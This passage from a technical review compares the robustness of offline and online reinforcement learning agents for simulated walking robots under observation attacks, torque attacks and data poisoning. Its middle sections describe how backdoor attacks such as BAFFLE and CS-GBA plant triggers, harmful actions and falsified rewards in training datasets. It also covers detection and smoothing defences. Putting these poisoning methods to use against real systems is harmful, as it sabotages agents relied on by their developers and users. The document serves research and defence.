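An actor that outputs the same torques whatever it observes is unaffected by false observations, but altered torques can still make it fall. Another actor might recover well from altered torques yet change its output drastically after a tiny error in its observations, so testing it with altered torques would miss its main weakness.

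An agent that recovers poorly from wrong torques should do so regardless of their cause, so that part of the result is the most likely to carry over to observation attacks. A fast gait that leaves little room for error would also be a problem under either attack.

The measured shares cannot be applied to observation attacks, because the shares depend on how large an action error each attacker can cause. The torque attack has the same limit on proportional error for every agent, but the error from an observation attack depends on the actor's sensitivity. The torque attack also cannot reverse the direction of a joint's torque, since 1 + δ stays positive, whereas a false observation can. The torque attack's proportional errors stay fixed for the whole run and the agent sees the robot's true position, so the agent can correct some of the damage. An observation attacker can change the error at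 every step and hide its effect from the agent.

Conservatism may also be less of a handicap against false observations than against altered actions. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, argue that it conflicts with robustness to altered torques, because the agent may need compensating actions that the dataset lacks. If a motor delivers only 70% of the requested torque, for example, the agent must request about 43% more than usual. Under an observation attack, the usual action for the true state is still a good one, and the agent only has to keep choosing it despite the false observation. Ayabe and colleagues accept that the usual defences against false observations, which stabilise the actor's output, are compatible with conservative training.

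### Online agents under observation attack

Recent papers report many scores for ordinary online agents under observation attack. Nakanishi and colleagues tested PPO and SAC in 2025, and Li and colleagues tested standard policy-gradient training at the same nominal budgets. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, under the action-difference attack, and under the most damaging attack.

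| Robot (budget) | PPO, Nakanishi and colleagues | SAC, Nakanishi and colleagues | Standard training, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 5,917 / 3,821 / −128 | 10,985 / 3,288 / −51 | 5,048 / 918 / −213 |
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,018 / 2,463 / 871 | 3,199 / 3,194 / 2,979 | 3,081 / 1,763 / 79 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 3,895 / 3,921 / 540 | 5,866 / 4,288 / 337 | 4,662 / 4,507 / 336 |
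| Ant (0.15) | 5,628 / 2,968 / −404 | 6,583 / −27 / −1,953 | 5,381 / 1,768 / −3,107 |

In 11 of the 12 cases, the worst attack removed more than 70% of the return. The exception was SAC on Hopper, where the agent kept 93% of its return. One possible reason is that SAC rewards an agent for varying its actions, which earlier theoretical work linked to robustness against changes in the environment.

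SAC was not always more robust than PPO, though. On Ant, uniform random noise cut SAC's return from 6,583 to 996 but left PPO's almost unchanged at 5,586. Comparing an offline Ant agent with SAC instead of PPO could therefore reverse the conclusion about whether the offline agent is more fragile.

The HalfCheetah results show why comparing these returns with the offline scores from other papers doesn't work. Under the action-difference attack, the PPO agent of Nakanishi and colleagues kept 65% of its return, while the online agent of Li and colleagues kept 18% with the same nominal budget. The expert-trained TD3+BC agents that Nguyen and colleagues attacked kept about 30%, so they look fragile compared with the first online agent but robust compared with the second. The two online results differ more from each other than the offline result does from either of them.

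The attack budgets do not match either. The offline HalfCheetah test used 0.05, a third of the online budget, and *MICRO* (2023), a study of another offline algorithm, varied the budget from 0 to 0.2. The papers also select and average their agents differently. Nakanishi and colleagues, for instance, report results for the median agent from several training runs, tested over 20 episodes.

Using the worst-case returns would bias the comparison in the other direction. Online agents would look more fragile partly because they had faced stronger attacks, including attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which the main offline tests did not use.

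### Fine-tuning an offline agent against an attacker

The 2025 follow-up by Ayabe and colleagues comes closer to a controlled comparison, because it trains the same agent first offline and then online. The attacks again alter torques. The researchers trained TD3+BC on expert data for five million steps, then removed the imitation term and continued with ordinary TD3 in the simulator for another million steps.

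They fine-tuned separate copies of the agent with no torque errors, with random errors, and with errors chosen by differential evolution. They computed the chosen errors in advance against the offline agent and applied them with a probability of 0.5 on Hopper and 0.1 on the other robots. For comparison, they trained agents online from scratch against an attacker. The table gives normalised scores without an attack and then under attack, averaged over five training runs.

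| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 111.1 → 13.7 | 96.6 → 12.1 | 119.9 → −21.0 |
| Fine-tuned without errors | 88.5 → 16.7 | 92.7 → 41.0 | 127.7 → 32.9 |
| Fine-tuned with random errors | 102.5 → 57.4 | 93.7 → 51.7 | 134.2 → 56.2 |
| Fine-tuned against the attacker | 84.3 → 83.5 | 89.7 → 55.3 | 130.0 → 91.6 |
| Online from scratch against an attacker | 80.9 → 57.0 | 34.2 → 27.6 | 34.4 → 24.0 |

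Fine-tuning against the attacker gave the highest score under attack on every robot. It lowered normal performance by about 27 points on Hopper and raised it on Ant. The agents trained from scratch are a weak baseline on HalfCheetah and Ant, where they scored only about 34 even without an attack. But on HalfCheetah they kept 81% of their score under attack, compared with 62% for the fine-tuned agents.

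The agents fine-tuned without errors matter most for comparing offline and online learning. Although they were never attacked during training, their score under attack rose from 12.1 to 41.0 on HalfCheetah and from −21.0 to 32.9 on Ant, but by only three points on Hopper. Their normal scores hardly fell on HalfCheetah and rose on Ant. This suggests that ordinary online experience can make an expert-trained agent less fragile without making it slower, so a fast gait cannot fully explain the earlier gap.

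There are two reasons to be careful about this reading. Fine-tuning both removed the imitation term and added new experience, so either change might have helped. More seriously, according to the paper's appendix, the attacks used in the evaluation were generated from the pretrained agent, so they may work less well on the fine-tuned one. Searching for new attacks against each fine-tuned agent would show how much of the improvement is real.

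The benefit extended to another offline algorithm, IQL. Fine-tuning IQL agents with SAC for three million steps raised their scores under attack from 15.8 to 66.9 on Hopper and from 4.9 to 65.9 on HalfCheetah. In these runs, the probability of an attack rose as the agent's score improved and fell when the score fell. With TD3, this schedule preserved normal performance better than steadily increasing the probability did. After three million steps on Hopper, agents trained on the score-based schedule scored 97.5 without an attack and 81.5 under one, compared with 76.5 and 79.1 for the steady increase.

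Robustness to one attacker did not always extend to another. In a further test, an attacker used the pretrained agent's critic to choose new torque errors at every step. On Ant, the offline agent scored 72.1 under this attack, but 49.6 after three million steps of fine-tuning against the fixed errors. If fine-tuning against one torque attack can increase the damage from another, it may not protect against false observations.

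Fine-tuning with false observations may also be harder. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) reports that all the algorithms it tested struggled to improve when their observations were corrupted during training, mainly because the corruption disrupted exploration. It also distorted the targets from which the critic learns. A simulator can avoid this second problem by giving the actor false observations while storing correct transitions for the critic. A robot learning outside a simulator can't do the same, because it has only its own sensors and no separate record of the true state.

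## Tampering with the observations in the training data

An offline agent learns only from its dataset, whose observations often come from someone else. An attacker who edits the dataset can therefore harm the agent before deployment, without touching its sensors. *Baffle* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) points out that this attacker could be anyone who supplies or maintains a public dataset.

Poisoned records can mislead both online and offline agents, but only an online agent gathers new experience that can correct them. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that offline training is strictly harder to defend against poisoning than online training. The proof covers only linear Markov decision processes, a simplified class of environments, so the result may not hold for walking robots.

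Some attackers may simply want to make the agent worse at its task. Others may want to plant a backdoor, so that the agent behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its observations.

### General corruption

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, introduced a test of general corruption that later work has reused. They pick 30% of the transitions in a dataset at random and alter one element of each: the state, the action, the reward or the next state. A random change to a state is

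ŝᵢ = sᵢ + λᵢ × (standard deviation of coordinate i), with each λᵢ uniform between −ε and ε

The attack uses a perturbation budget ε of 1, which is 20 times the 0.05 common in deployment attacks. It leaves the action, reward and next state unchanged, so the altered record pairs a real action with a state the robot was not in.

In the adversarial version, the attacker chooses the λᵢ by gradient descent. The attacker first trains an EDAC agent on the clean data, then looks for the false state in which that agent's critics give the recorded action the lowest value. An actor that imitates the altered record learns to take that action in the state where it seems to do the most harm.

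The same two procedures apply to next states. Yang, Zhong and colleagues call this dynamics corruption, because a false next state misrepresents what the action led to. In a real log, one faulty sensor reading would usually appear twice, as the next state of one transition and the state of the following one. The test corrupts the two separately, so their effects can be compared.

### How a false next state spreads

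IQL trains its critic towards the target r + γV(s′), where V is its estimate of a state's value. Suppose the reward r is 1, γ is 0.99 and the true next state has a value of 90. The correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.1. If the false next state looks like a falling robot and has a value of 5, the target becomes 5.95.

A critic trained with a squared loss predicts roughly the average target of similar records, and one false record in ten lowers that average by 8.4. If the state's value falls by the same amount, the targets of records that lead to this state fall by 8.3. The error is still 7.6 ten steps earlier, even though nobody altered the earlier records.

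A false state pairs the target in its own record with the wrong state, without changing the target itself. A false reward changes the target directly, but by a limited amount. Yang, Zhong and colleagues replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30 and found little change in the overall distribution of targets. False next states gave the distribution heavy tails, with a few targets extremely far from the rest. IQL generally scored much lower where the tails were heavier.

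### IQL and Robust IQL

Robust IQL makes three changes to IQL. It normalises the observations, and it replaces the critic's squared loss with the Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors:

loss(x) = x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

With δ = 1, a target that is wrong by 84 has no more influence on the critic than one that is wrong by 1. In the example above, the critic's estimate would fall by about 0.11 instead of 8.4.

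The third change is to how IQL combines its critics' estimates. Standard implementations train two critics and use the lower estimate. This usually helps, because the critics' estimates tend to differ on corrupted records and taking the lower one reduces those records' influence. When the targets have heavy tails, however, repeatedly taking the minimum can drive the estimates down without limit. Robust IQL instead trains three or five critics and uses a chosen quantile of their estimates, such as the second-lowest of five.

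The table shows normalised scores for agents trained on randomly corrupted versions of D4RL's medium-replay datasets. Each score is an average over four training runs, and every agent received true observations during testing.

| Robot and corrupted element | Imitation | EDAC | CQL | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, state | 33.4 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 21.4 | 27.3 |
| Walker2d, state | 9.6 | −0.2 | 19.4 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
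| Hopper, state | 21.5 | 1.0 | 42.8 | 52.0 | 62.4 |
| HalfCheetah, next state | 35.8 | 1.5 | 29.2 | 36.7 | 43.1 |
| Walker2d, next state | 16.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 17.7 | 78.2 |
| Hopper, next state | 19.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 51.5 |

Robust IQL outperforms IQL mainly on data with false next states, where its average score is 57.6 compared with 18.6. With false states, the averages are 39.4 and 33.5. Yang, Zhong and colleagues suggest that false states remain difficult because they add another mismatch between the training data and what the agent encounters later.

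IQL's relative resilience seems to come from training its actor to imitate recorded actions, because errors in the critic can then only change how much weight each action gets. In a variant that kept IQL's way of learning values but trained the actor to maximise the critic's estimate, the score under mixed corruption fell almost to zero.

They also proved a bound on the return that IQL loses to corruption. Besides ordinary imitation errors, it contains the term

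2R/(1 − γ)² × √(Mζ/N)

R is the largest possible reward, N the number of records, ζ the total amount of corruption, and M a measure of how poorly the data cover the relevant actions. The term shrinks towards zero if ζ grows more slowly than N. But an attacker who always corrupts 30% of the records makes ζ grow in proportion to N, so more data would not shrink the term. With γ = 0.99, the term is also larger than any possible loss unless Mζ/N is below 0.0001. The theorem therefore does not explain the scores in the table.

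Averaged over all four elements, adversarial corruption did more damage than random corruption, but it often did less when only the states were corrupted. CQL's score on Walker2d was 61.8 after adversarial corruption and 19.4 after random corruption, and Robust IQL's scores were 70.0 and 28.4. The attacker minimises one critic's estimate for one record at a time, which may not be an effective way to damage an agent trained on the whole dataset.

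Robust IQL's scores may also be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose its settings separately for each robot and each type of corruption. On HalfCheetah, δ was 0.1 for randomly corrupted states and 3.0 for randomly corrupted next states. Someone who downloads a suspect dataset does not know which element an attacker has changed and cannot tune the agent by running it.

### Corruption that continues into fine-tuning

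If the training data are suspect, online experience might seem to be the remedy. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* tests a case in which the new experience is corrupted too. The agent sees true states while it acts, but the program corrupts the transitions as it stores them for training, with a probability of 0.5. The offline data have the usual 30% corruption. These are the scores before and after fine-tuning with randomly corrupted states:

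| Robot | IQL | Robust IQL | RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 21.4 → 21.7 | 19.7 → 21.3 | 19.7 → 22.5 |
| Walker2d | 8.7 → 17.0 | 32.2 → 17.0 | 32.2 → 30.5 |
| Hopper | 75.8 → 36.1 | 78.3 → 29.2 | 78.3 → 73.1 |

Fine-tuning more than halved both IQL scores on Hopper. RPEX, the study's proposed method, mostly prevented the loss but produced no real improvement. When the actions were corrupted instead of the states, RPEX raised Hopper's score from 75.9 to 112.6, so the method can learn from corrupted experience when the observations are correct.

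The study traces part of the problem to the policy's action distribution. Corruption gives it heavy tails, so extreme actions keep a small probability. They do little harm in an offline test, where the agent takes its most probable action, but during fine-tuning the agent samples actions and so tries the extreme ones. RPEX freezes the offline policy and trains a second one beside it. Each proposes an action, and the program chooses between them by estimated value, with an extra weight of

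(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / π(a | s)

An action whose estimated value is 2 below the state's value gets a weight of −4 if its probability density is 0.5, but −200 if the density is 0.01. So the rule mainly suppresses actions that look both bad and unlikely. It still relies on a critic trained on corrupted data, which may be why it helps least when the states or next states are false.

Scores from different studies are again hard to compare. After nominally the same corruption of Walker2d's states, offline IQL scored 27.2 in the 2023 study and 8.7 in this one.

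### Planting a backdoor

BAFFLE, the method of Gong and colleagues, needs only the dataset. The attacker first trains an agent on the dataset to minimise the return, which reveals harmful actions for many states. The attacker then alters a share of the records so that each contains the trigger, a harmful action and a falsely high reward. Any agent trained on the altered dataset may learn that the harmful action leads to a high reward when the trigger is present.

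On the walking robots, the trigger was a fixed, ordinary value in three of the velocity readings. In a driving task with camera images, it was a small white patch in one corner. Gong and colleagues altered 10% of each dataset and trained agents with nine algorithms. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents performed 3.4% worse on average than agents trained on clean data. The table shows the poisoned agents' returns without the trigger and with a trigger lasting 20 time steps.

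| Task | BCQ | CQL | IQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,331 → 1,552 | 3,075 → 1,951 | 3,570 → 858 | 3,564 → 732 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,635 → 2,025 | 4,700 → 1,710 | 4,451 → 1,586 | 4,555 → 1,924 |
| Walker2d | 2,883 → 1,185 | 3,507 → 1,656 | 1,629 → 724 | 2,946 → 796 |
| Driving | 221 → 23 | 419 → 216 | 420 → 379 | 49 → −18 |

Across the nine algorithms, the average drop in return was 63.2% on Hopper, 53.9% on HalfCheetah, 64.7% on Walker2d and 47.4% in the driving task. Gong and colleagues measured these drops relative to the return of the deliberately bad agent, so the figures differ slightly from percentages calculated from the table.

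Twenty steps are 2% of a full 1,000-step run on the robots. The trigger began at a random step, so if it stopped a robot permanently, it would remove about half the return on average. Losses of this size suggest that the robots rarely recovered. When the 20 trigger steps were spread out, one in every 50, the average drops on the three robots were only 28.3%, 12.9% and 14.9%.

Gong and colleagues showed the trigger to agents trained on clean data to check whether the altered observation was harmful by itself. It had little effect, so most of the damage to the poisoned agents came from what they had learned.

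Online experience protects less against triggers than against general corruption. An agent that explores an environment without the trigger never learns that its response to the trigger is wrong. Fine-tuning on clean records has the same weakness. When Gong and colleagues fine-tuned agents for a tenth of the original training time, performance with the trigger changed by −0.9% to 8.1%. A developer who tests the agent without the trigger before deployment will also see normal behaviour.

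### Backdoors against conservative algorithms

Conservative training appears to filter out some of this poisoning. With the 20-step trigger, CQL's average drop over the four tasks was 49.5%, compared with 61.9% for TD3+BC and 59.9% for imitation. According to *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), earlier attacks used triggers and actions too unlike the rest of the data, so CQL lowered the value of the harmful actions despite their false rewards. The paper adds that choosing at random which records to alter wastes many alterations on records with little influence on the critic.

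The first explanation is incomplete. CQL's extra loss raises the value of each recorded action in its own record, including any harmful action an attacker has written into the dataset. Any filtering must therefore come from how the networks generalise, for example from the many clean records that pair similar states with other actions.

CS-GBA alters only 5% of the records, choosing those that a critic predicts least accurately, on the grounds that they affect training most. Its trigger is a sensor reading that is plausible on its own but does not fit the robot's other readings, and its harmful actions stay close to recorded ones. Zhao and colleagues compared it with BAFFLE, which altered 10% of the records, on three medium datasets. The results below are for Walker2d.

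| Agent and attack | No trigger | Every 10 steps | Every 20 steps | 20 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, BAFFLE | 3,402 | 1,336 | 3,234 | 2,175 |
| CQL, CS-GBA | 3,430 | 452 | 3,166 | 1,791 |
| IQL, BAFFLE | 1,227 | 511 | 896 | 825 |
| IQL, CS-GBA | 1,429 | 141 | 877 | 829 |
| BCQ, BAFFLE | 2,052 | 1,081 | 1,344 | 2,015 |
| BCQ, CS-GBA | 2,035 | 372 | 1,078 | 1,169 |

CS-GBA did much more damage than BAFFLE when the trigger appeared every 10 steps. When it appeared every 20 steps, both attacks barely affected CQL, and the difference between them on IQL was small. On HalfCheetah, even with the more frequent trigger, CQL's return was only slightly lower under CS-GBA (2,873) than under BAFFLE (2,944). On Hopper, BAFFLE damaged BCQ slightly more than CS-GBA did when the trigger lasted 10 or 20 steps in a row.

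The choice of records seems to matter. When Zhao and colleagues picked 5% of the records at random and left the rest of the method unchanged, CQL's return on Walker2d with the frequent trigger was 2,972 instead of 452. Altering more records made the attack easier to notice. With 10% altered, CQL's return without the trigger fell from 3,430 to 2,382 on Walker2d and from 1,941 to 937 on Hopper.

These claims need independent confirmation. The tables give averages without any measure of spread, and BAFFLE's results vary between studies. For CQL on Walker2d with a trigger every 10 steps, Gong and colleagues report a return of 2,297, while Zhao and colleagues measured 1,336. This gap is larger than CS-GBA's advantage over BAFFLE in the same test. Zhao and colleagues also judged how well the attack stays hidden by the agent's return without the trigger, and did not run a detector on the altered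 data.

### Detection and certified defences

Gong and colleagues tested detectors against BAFFLE. Activation clustering groups records by the network's internal response to them and flags an unusually small group. About 10% of the records it flagged on Hopper were poisoned, and about 5% on HalfCheetah. If a tenth of all the records were poisoned, flagging records at random would do about as well. Activation clustering worked better in the driving task, where 39% of the flagged records were poisoned, perhaps because the white patch used as a trigger there stands out more than an ordinary velocity. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, identified only two of the 36 poisoned agents.

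COPA limits how much influence poisoned records can have, without trying to find them. It uses a fixed rule to assign each recorded run, or trajectory, to a group (one of 50, for example) and trains a separate policy on each group. At deployment, the policies vote on the action. Adding or removing one trajectory affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 32 policies vote to brake and 18 to accelerate. Each policy that switches sides reduces the lead of 14 by two, so adding or removing up to six trajectories cannot change the decision to brake. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new trajectories may belong to different groups. COPA can also combine votes from several recent steps. This helped in the video game Freeway, where the best action often stays the same for a while, but generally did not help in Breakout or in a highway-driving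 simulator.

COPA's second guarantee is a lower bound on the return. To compute it, COPA follows every sequence of actions that a given amount of poisoning could cause and takes the lowest return. Wu, Li and colleagues assume a deterministic environment and a fixed starting state for this calculation.

Neither guarantee extends easily to walking robots. Voting requires a short list of possible actions, but a robot's torques can take any value. Each policy also learns from only a fiftieth of the data. Above all, COPA assumes that the attacker alters few trajectories, but BAFFLE spreads its changes over individual records. If an attacker alters a random 10% of records, a trajectory of 100 steps has less than a 0.003% chance of containing no altered records, so almost every group would contain some and the guarantee would no longer apply.

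### Why robustness to poisoned data is not enough

Let π be the actor trained on clean data and π̃ the one trained on poisoned data. Robustness to poisoning means that both respond similarly to the same true state:

π̃(s) ≈ π(s)

Robustness to an observation attack means that one actor responds similarly to a true state and a false one:

π(ŝ) ≈ π(s)

A defence against poisoned training data does not necessarily protect an agent from changes to its observations after training. Suppose clean data would produce the actor a = 3x − 4y, where x and y are the observed values. A perfect defence against poisoning would recover exactly this actor, but an attacker who can change x and y by up to 0.05 each could still shift its action by 0.35.

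An agent's robustness to altered observations in its training data can differ greatly from its robustness to altered observations at deployment. After Yang, Zhong and colleagues shifted 30% of the states in HalfCheetah's medium-expert data by up to one standard deviation, IQL still scored 71.0 when tested with true observations. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, IQL trained on unaltered data for the same task fell to 3.8 when an attacker changed its observations by at most 0.025. Their units are uncertain, but the difference is large. EDAC showed the opposite pattern on Walker2d. It averaged 95.1 under uniform noise at deployment but scored −0.2 after random corruption of the states in its training data, although the datasets and error sizes differed.

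Randomly corrupting the recorded states might even make an actor less sensitive to small changes in its observations, because it trains the actor to give the same action for a range of nearby observations. The Robust IQL tests cannot show whether this happens, because the agents always received true observations at deployment.

Robustness at deployment does not guarantee safety from poisoning either. An actor can respond smoothly to small errors and still have learned the wrong action from false records. Smoothness within a small budget may not remove a backdoor, because the trigger can lie far outside that budget. For example, lowering a velocity from one standard deviation above its usual value to the usual value is a change 20 times as large as a budget of 0.05 allows.

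## Training smoother actors and critics

An attacker who can change an observation only slightly does little harm if the actor outputs nearly the same action for every observation within that range. Smoothing trains the actor, the critic or both so that small changes to an observation barely change their outputs. The protection is in the actor's weights, so the deployed agent needs no extra parts.

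### The basic penalty

To smooth an actor, the algorithm adds a term to its training loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × average over recorded states s of [ largest ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖² for ŝ in B(s) ]

During training, the algorithm runs the action-difference attack on each recorded state in a batch to search for the largest difference in the actor's action. It then adjusts the actor's weights to shrink that difference, and λ sets how much this penalty counts relative to the usual loss. The critic's penalty has the same form, [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a)]², with the recorded action a in both terms.

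None of this requires interaction with the environment. The state s comes from the dataset, the algorithm generates ŝ, and the networks compute the outputs for both states. The algorithm doesn't need the reward or next state that would follow ŝ, because the robot is never actually in ŝ during an observation attack. Yang and colleagues build on SR²L, a 2020 method by Shen and colleagues that smooths both networks of an agent trained online.

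The two-number actor used earlier, a = 3x − 4y, shows what the penalty costs. At (0.2, −0.1) it outputs 1.0, and an attacker with ε = 0.05 can shift this by 0.35. Suppose that 1.0 is also the recorded action, and that training can only multiply both weights by a common factor c. The action becomes c and the attacker's shift 0.35c, so the loss is

(c − 1)² + λ(0.35c)²

With λ = 1, the best c is 0.89. The attacker's shift falls to 0.31, but the action is wrong by 0.11 even without an attack. With λ = 10, the shift falls to 0.16, but the error without an attack rises to 0.55.

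A neural network has more freedom than this because it can keep its output flat around each recorded state and change it in the gaps between them. But if two recorded states differ by no more than 2ε in every coordinate, the attacker can present the same false observation in both. An actor that is perfectly flat around each state must then give the same action in both, even if they require different ones.

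### High values that spread to unfamiliar states

Yang and colleagues found that smoothing a critic can spread the high value of a safe lean to a nearby dangerous lean that is missing from the dataset. An offline agent never tries the dangerous lean during training, so the estimate stays too high.

The difficulty is that ŝ could be a false reading of a robot that is still in s, or the true state of a robot that has moved. The value of s is right only for a false reading, but the smoothing penalty always treats ŝ as one. The ordinary critic target uses only recorded next states, so the inflated value does not enter it directly. However, the same weights compute the values of recorded and unrecorded states, so an error in one can spread to the other.

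Smoothing an actor does not by itself inflate value estimates, but it extends the recorded action to neighbouring states, where a robot about to fall might need a different action.

### The losses in RORL

RORL keeps the smoothing and adds a penalty to hold down the values of unfamiliar states. It starts from SAC-N with ten critics. For a recorded transition, each critic moves towards

target = r + γ [ lowest of the ten estimates Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′) ]

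where the current actor chooses a′. The last term, inherited from SAC, rewards the actor for varying its actions.

The second loss smooths each critic. Let δ = Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a), the amount by which the altered state looks better than the recorded one. The loss is

(1 − τ)δ² if δ > 0, and τδ² if δ < 0

Yang and colleagues set τ to 0.2. If the critic rates the altered state 2 higher than the original, the loss is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If it rates the altered state 2 lower, the loss is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The penalty for rating an altered state too low is therefore a quarter of the penalty for rating it too high by the same amount. They also tried τ = 0, which ignores low estimates, and the agent did poorly on Walker2d. They explain that a very small τ can make the critic overestimate recorded actions. This is plausible because the critic can also reduce a positive δ by raising Q(s, a).

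For the third loss, the current actor chooses an action â in an altered state, and each critic moves towards a target below its own estimate:

target = Q(ŝ, â) − λu(ŝ, â)

Here u is the standard deviation of the ten critics' estimates. If there were three critics and they estimated 40, 50 and 60, u would be 8.2, and with λ = 1 their targets would be 31.8, 41.8 and 51.8. If all three estimated 50, u would be zero and there would be no penalty. The penalty thus falls mainly on states and actions for which the critics have little data. For the Walker2d agents in the attack tests, λ starts at 1 and declines to 0.1, because a strong penalty throughout training could drive every value below zero.

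Finally, the actor minimises

−(lowest of the ten estimates Q(s, a)) + α log π(a | s) + β × largest D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

D is the average of the KL divergences in both directions. To find the worst ŝ for the smoothing terms, RORL draws up to 20 random states near s and keeps the one with the largest loss. A version that used gradient search took 72.7 seconds per thousand training steps, compared with 29.6 for random sampling, and produced agents of very similar robustness.

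### RORL under attack

Yang and colleagues compared RORL with EDAC and SAC-10 (SAC-N with ten critics), all trained on medium datasets. Scores are normalised and averaged over attack budgets from 0 to 0.3. Both targeted attacks used the gradient search. The last column also includes the two weaker attacks that pick the best of 50 draws.

| Robot and agent | Random noise | Action-difference | Critic attack | Mean of five attacks |
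|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RORL | 58.6 | 38.0 | 28.2 | 43.6 |
| HalfCheetah, EDAC | 59.2 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC-10 | 60.1 | 34.2 | 25.7 | 41.1 |
| Walker2d, RORL | 94.1 | 56.9 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| Walker2d, EDAC | 95.1 | 37.2 | 35.9 | 59.7 |
| Walker2d, SAC-10 | 48.2 | 23.0 | 18.5 | 31.2 |
| Hopper, RORL | 84.8 | 53.9 | 34.7 | 60.7 |
| Hopper, EDAC | 72.2 | 45.5 | 23.7 | 49.9 |
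| Hopper, SAC-10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

RORL had the highest score under every targeted attack. Under the strongest one, it led EDAC by 3.2 points on HalfCheetah, 7.4 on Walker2d and 11.0 on Hopper. However, RORL still lost more than half of the score it had under random noise. When the average gives more weight to large budgets, its Walker2d score under the critic attack drops from 43.3 to 26.7.

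The comparison with SAC-10 is useful only on HalfCheetah, since SAC-10 often failed to learn the other two tasks. On HalfCheetah, RORL does not penalize unfamiliar actions and its other settings match SAC-10's, so the two agents differ only in smoothing. Smoothing raised the score by 3.8 points under the action-difference attack and 2.5 under the critic attack, but lowered it by 1.5 under random noise.

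The ablation on Walker2d also suggests that smoothing contributes less to RORL's performance under attack than the penalty on unfamiliar actions does. The mean score over the five attacks was 71.2 for full RORL, 68.7 without critic smoothing, 65.3 without actor smoothing, and 45.2 without the penalty. The penalty may matter so much because training needs it to succeed at all. In a separate test with no attacks, Walker2d agents trained without the penalty scored close to SAC-N, which is unreliable on that task.

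Actor smoothing mattered for the gradient-based action-difference attack, which it resembles. Without it, the Walker2d score under that attack fell from 56.9 to 48.6, while the score without critic smoothing was 57.3. The small effect of critic smoothing is not surprising, because its loss has a weight of only 0.0001 and SAC-10 already averages out some roughness with its ten critics.

Critic smoothing is the slowest part of RORL because each of the ten critics must evaluate many altered states. Yang and colleagues suggest dropping it when computing time is short. On Hopper, a thousand training steps took 29.6 seconds with RORL, 17.9 with EDAC and 12.7 with SAC-10, or about 25, 15 and 11 hours for the full three million steps. PBRL, an earlier ensemble method that penalises unfamiliar actions only in recorded states, would need 86 hours, though much of the difference comes from how efficiently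 each implementation runs its critics in parallel.

### What the linear theory proves

RORL comes with a theorem for linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features φ(s, a). In this setting, the uncertainty about a value is proportional to

Γ(s, a) = β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

The matrix Λ measures how much training data there is in each direction of the feature space. More data makes Λ larger and Γ smaller. The learned policy falls short of the best policy by at most the sum of Γ along the best policy's path.

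Smoothing adds another matrix to the Λ of PBRL. If the features of the altered states vary in every direction, the added matrix is strictly positive, so Γ shrinks and the bound tightens. For example, with a single feature equal to 1, raising Λ from 100 to 121 would lower Γ from β/10 to β/11.

The theorem doesn't cover attacks, because both policies in it receive true observations. It bounds only the return the agent loses through a shortage of data. The upper bound on this loss is smaller for RORL than for PBRL, but that doesn't prove that RORL's actual loss is smaller. The proof also assumes correct targets for unfamiliar states and actions, whereas the algorithm has only its own estimates minus a penalty.

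The improvement can also be tiny. Yang and colleagues work out a special case in which the features are the state's coordinates. Smoothing then adds mε²/3 to Λ for m records, while the records contribute about m for a normalised coordinate. With ε = 0.03, the addition is 0.03% of the records' contribution, and Γ falls by about 0.015%. The addition matters more in directions where the recorded states hardly vary.

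### Smoothing TD3+BC

RORL needs ten critics. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether smoothing would also help a simpler algorithm, TD3+BC, and applied it to one network at a time. During training, a chosen attack generates false observations. The "actor defence" penalises the squared change these cause in the action, and the "critic defence" penalises the squared change in the estimated value. Neither uses RORL's asymmetry or its penalty on unfamiliar states.

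Across the three robots, three datasets and four attacks, the actor defence raised the aggregate score from 0.53 to 0.57, and the critic defence raised it to 0.55. The score was 0.87 without an attack or a defence, so the defences recovered about 12% and 6% of the loss. The paper reports improvements of 11% and 10%, but the printed scores give 7.5% and 3.8%, and rounding could raise these to at most 9.5% and 5.7%.

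These aggregates are interquartile means. Ordinary averages of the nine combinations of robot and dataset show where the gains arose:

| Defence | No attack | Random noise | Action-difference | Own critic | New critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 69.5 | 58.2 | 40.2 | 43.8 |
| Actor | 76.2 | 69.6 | 63.0 | 46.7 | 43.5 |
| Critic | 77.0 | 68.4 | 57.4 | 44.7 | 44.8 |

The actor defence helped against the action-difference attack and the attack that used the agent's own critic. When the attacker fitted a new critic instead, the defence gave no benefit on average. Part of the apparent gain against the second attack may therefore have come from a change in the agent's critic that made it less useful to the attacker, rather than from a more robust actor.

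The critic defence gave inconsistent results. Under the attack that uses the agent's own critic, it raised the score of the expert-trained Hopper agents from 79.3 to 99.2 but lowered that of the expert-trained Walker2d agents from 67.3 to 48.3. A smoother critic can protect a TD3+BC agent only indirectly, since the deployed agent does not use it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this defence needs data with both high returns and wide coverage, because it improved the aggregate score only on medium-expert data.

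The results may also overstate how well both defences work, because the researchers tried five penalty weights from 0.1 to 10 and reported the best results. Someone with only a dataset couldn't run the robot under attack to choose the weight.

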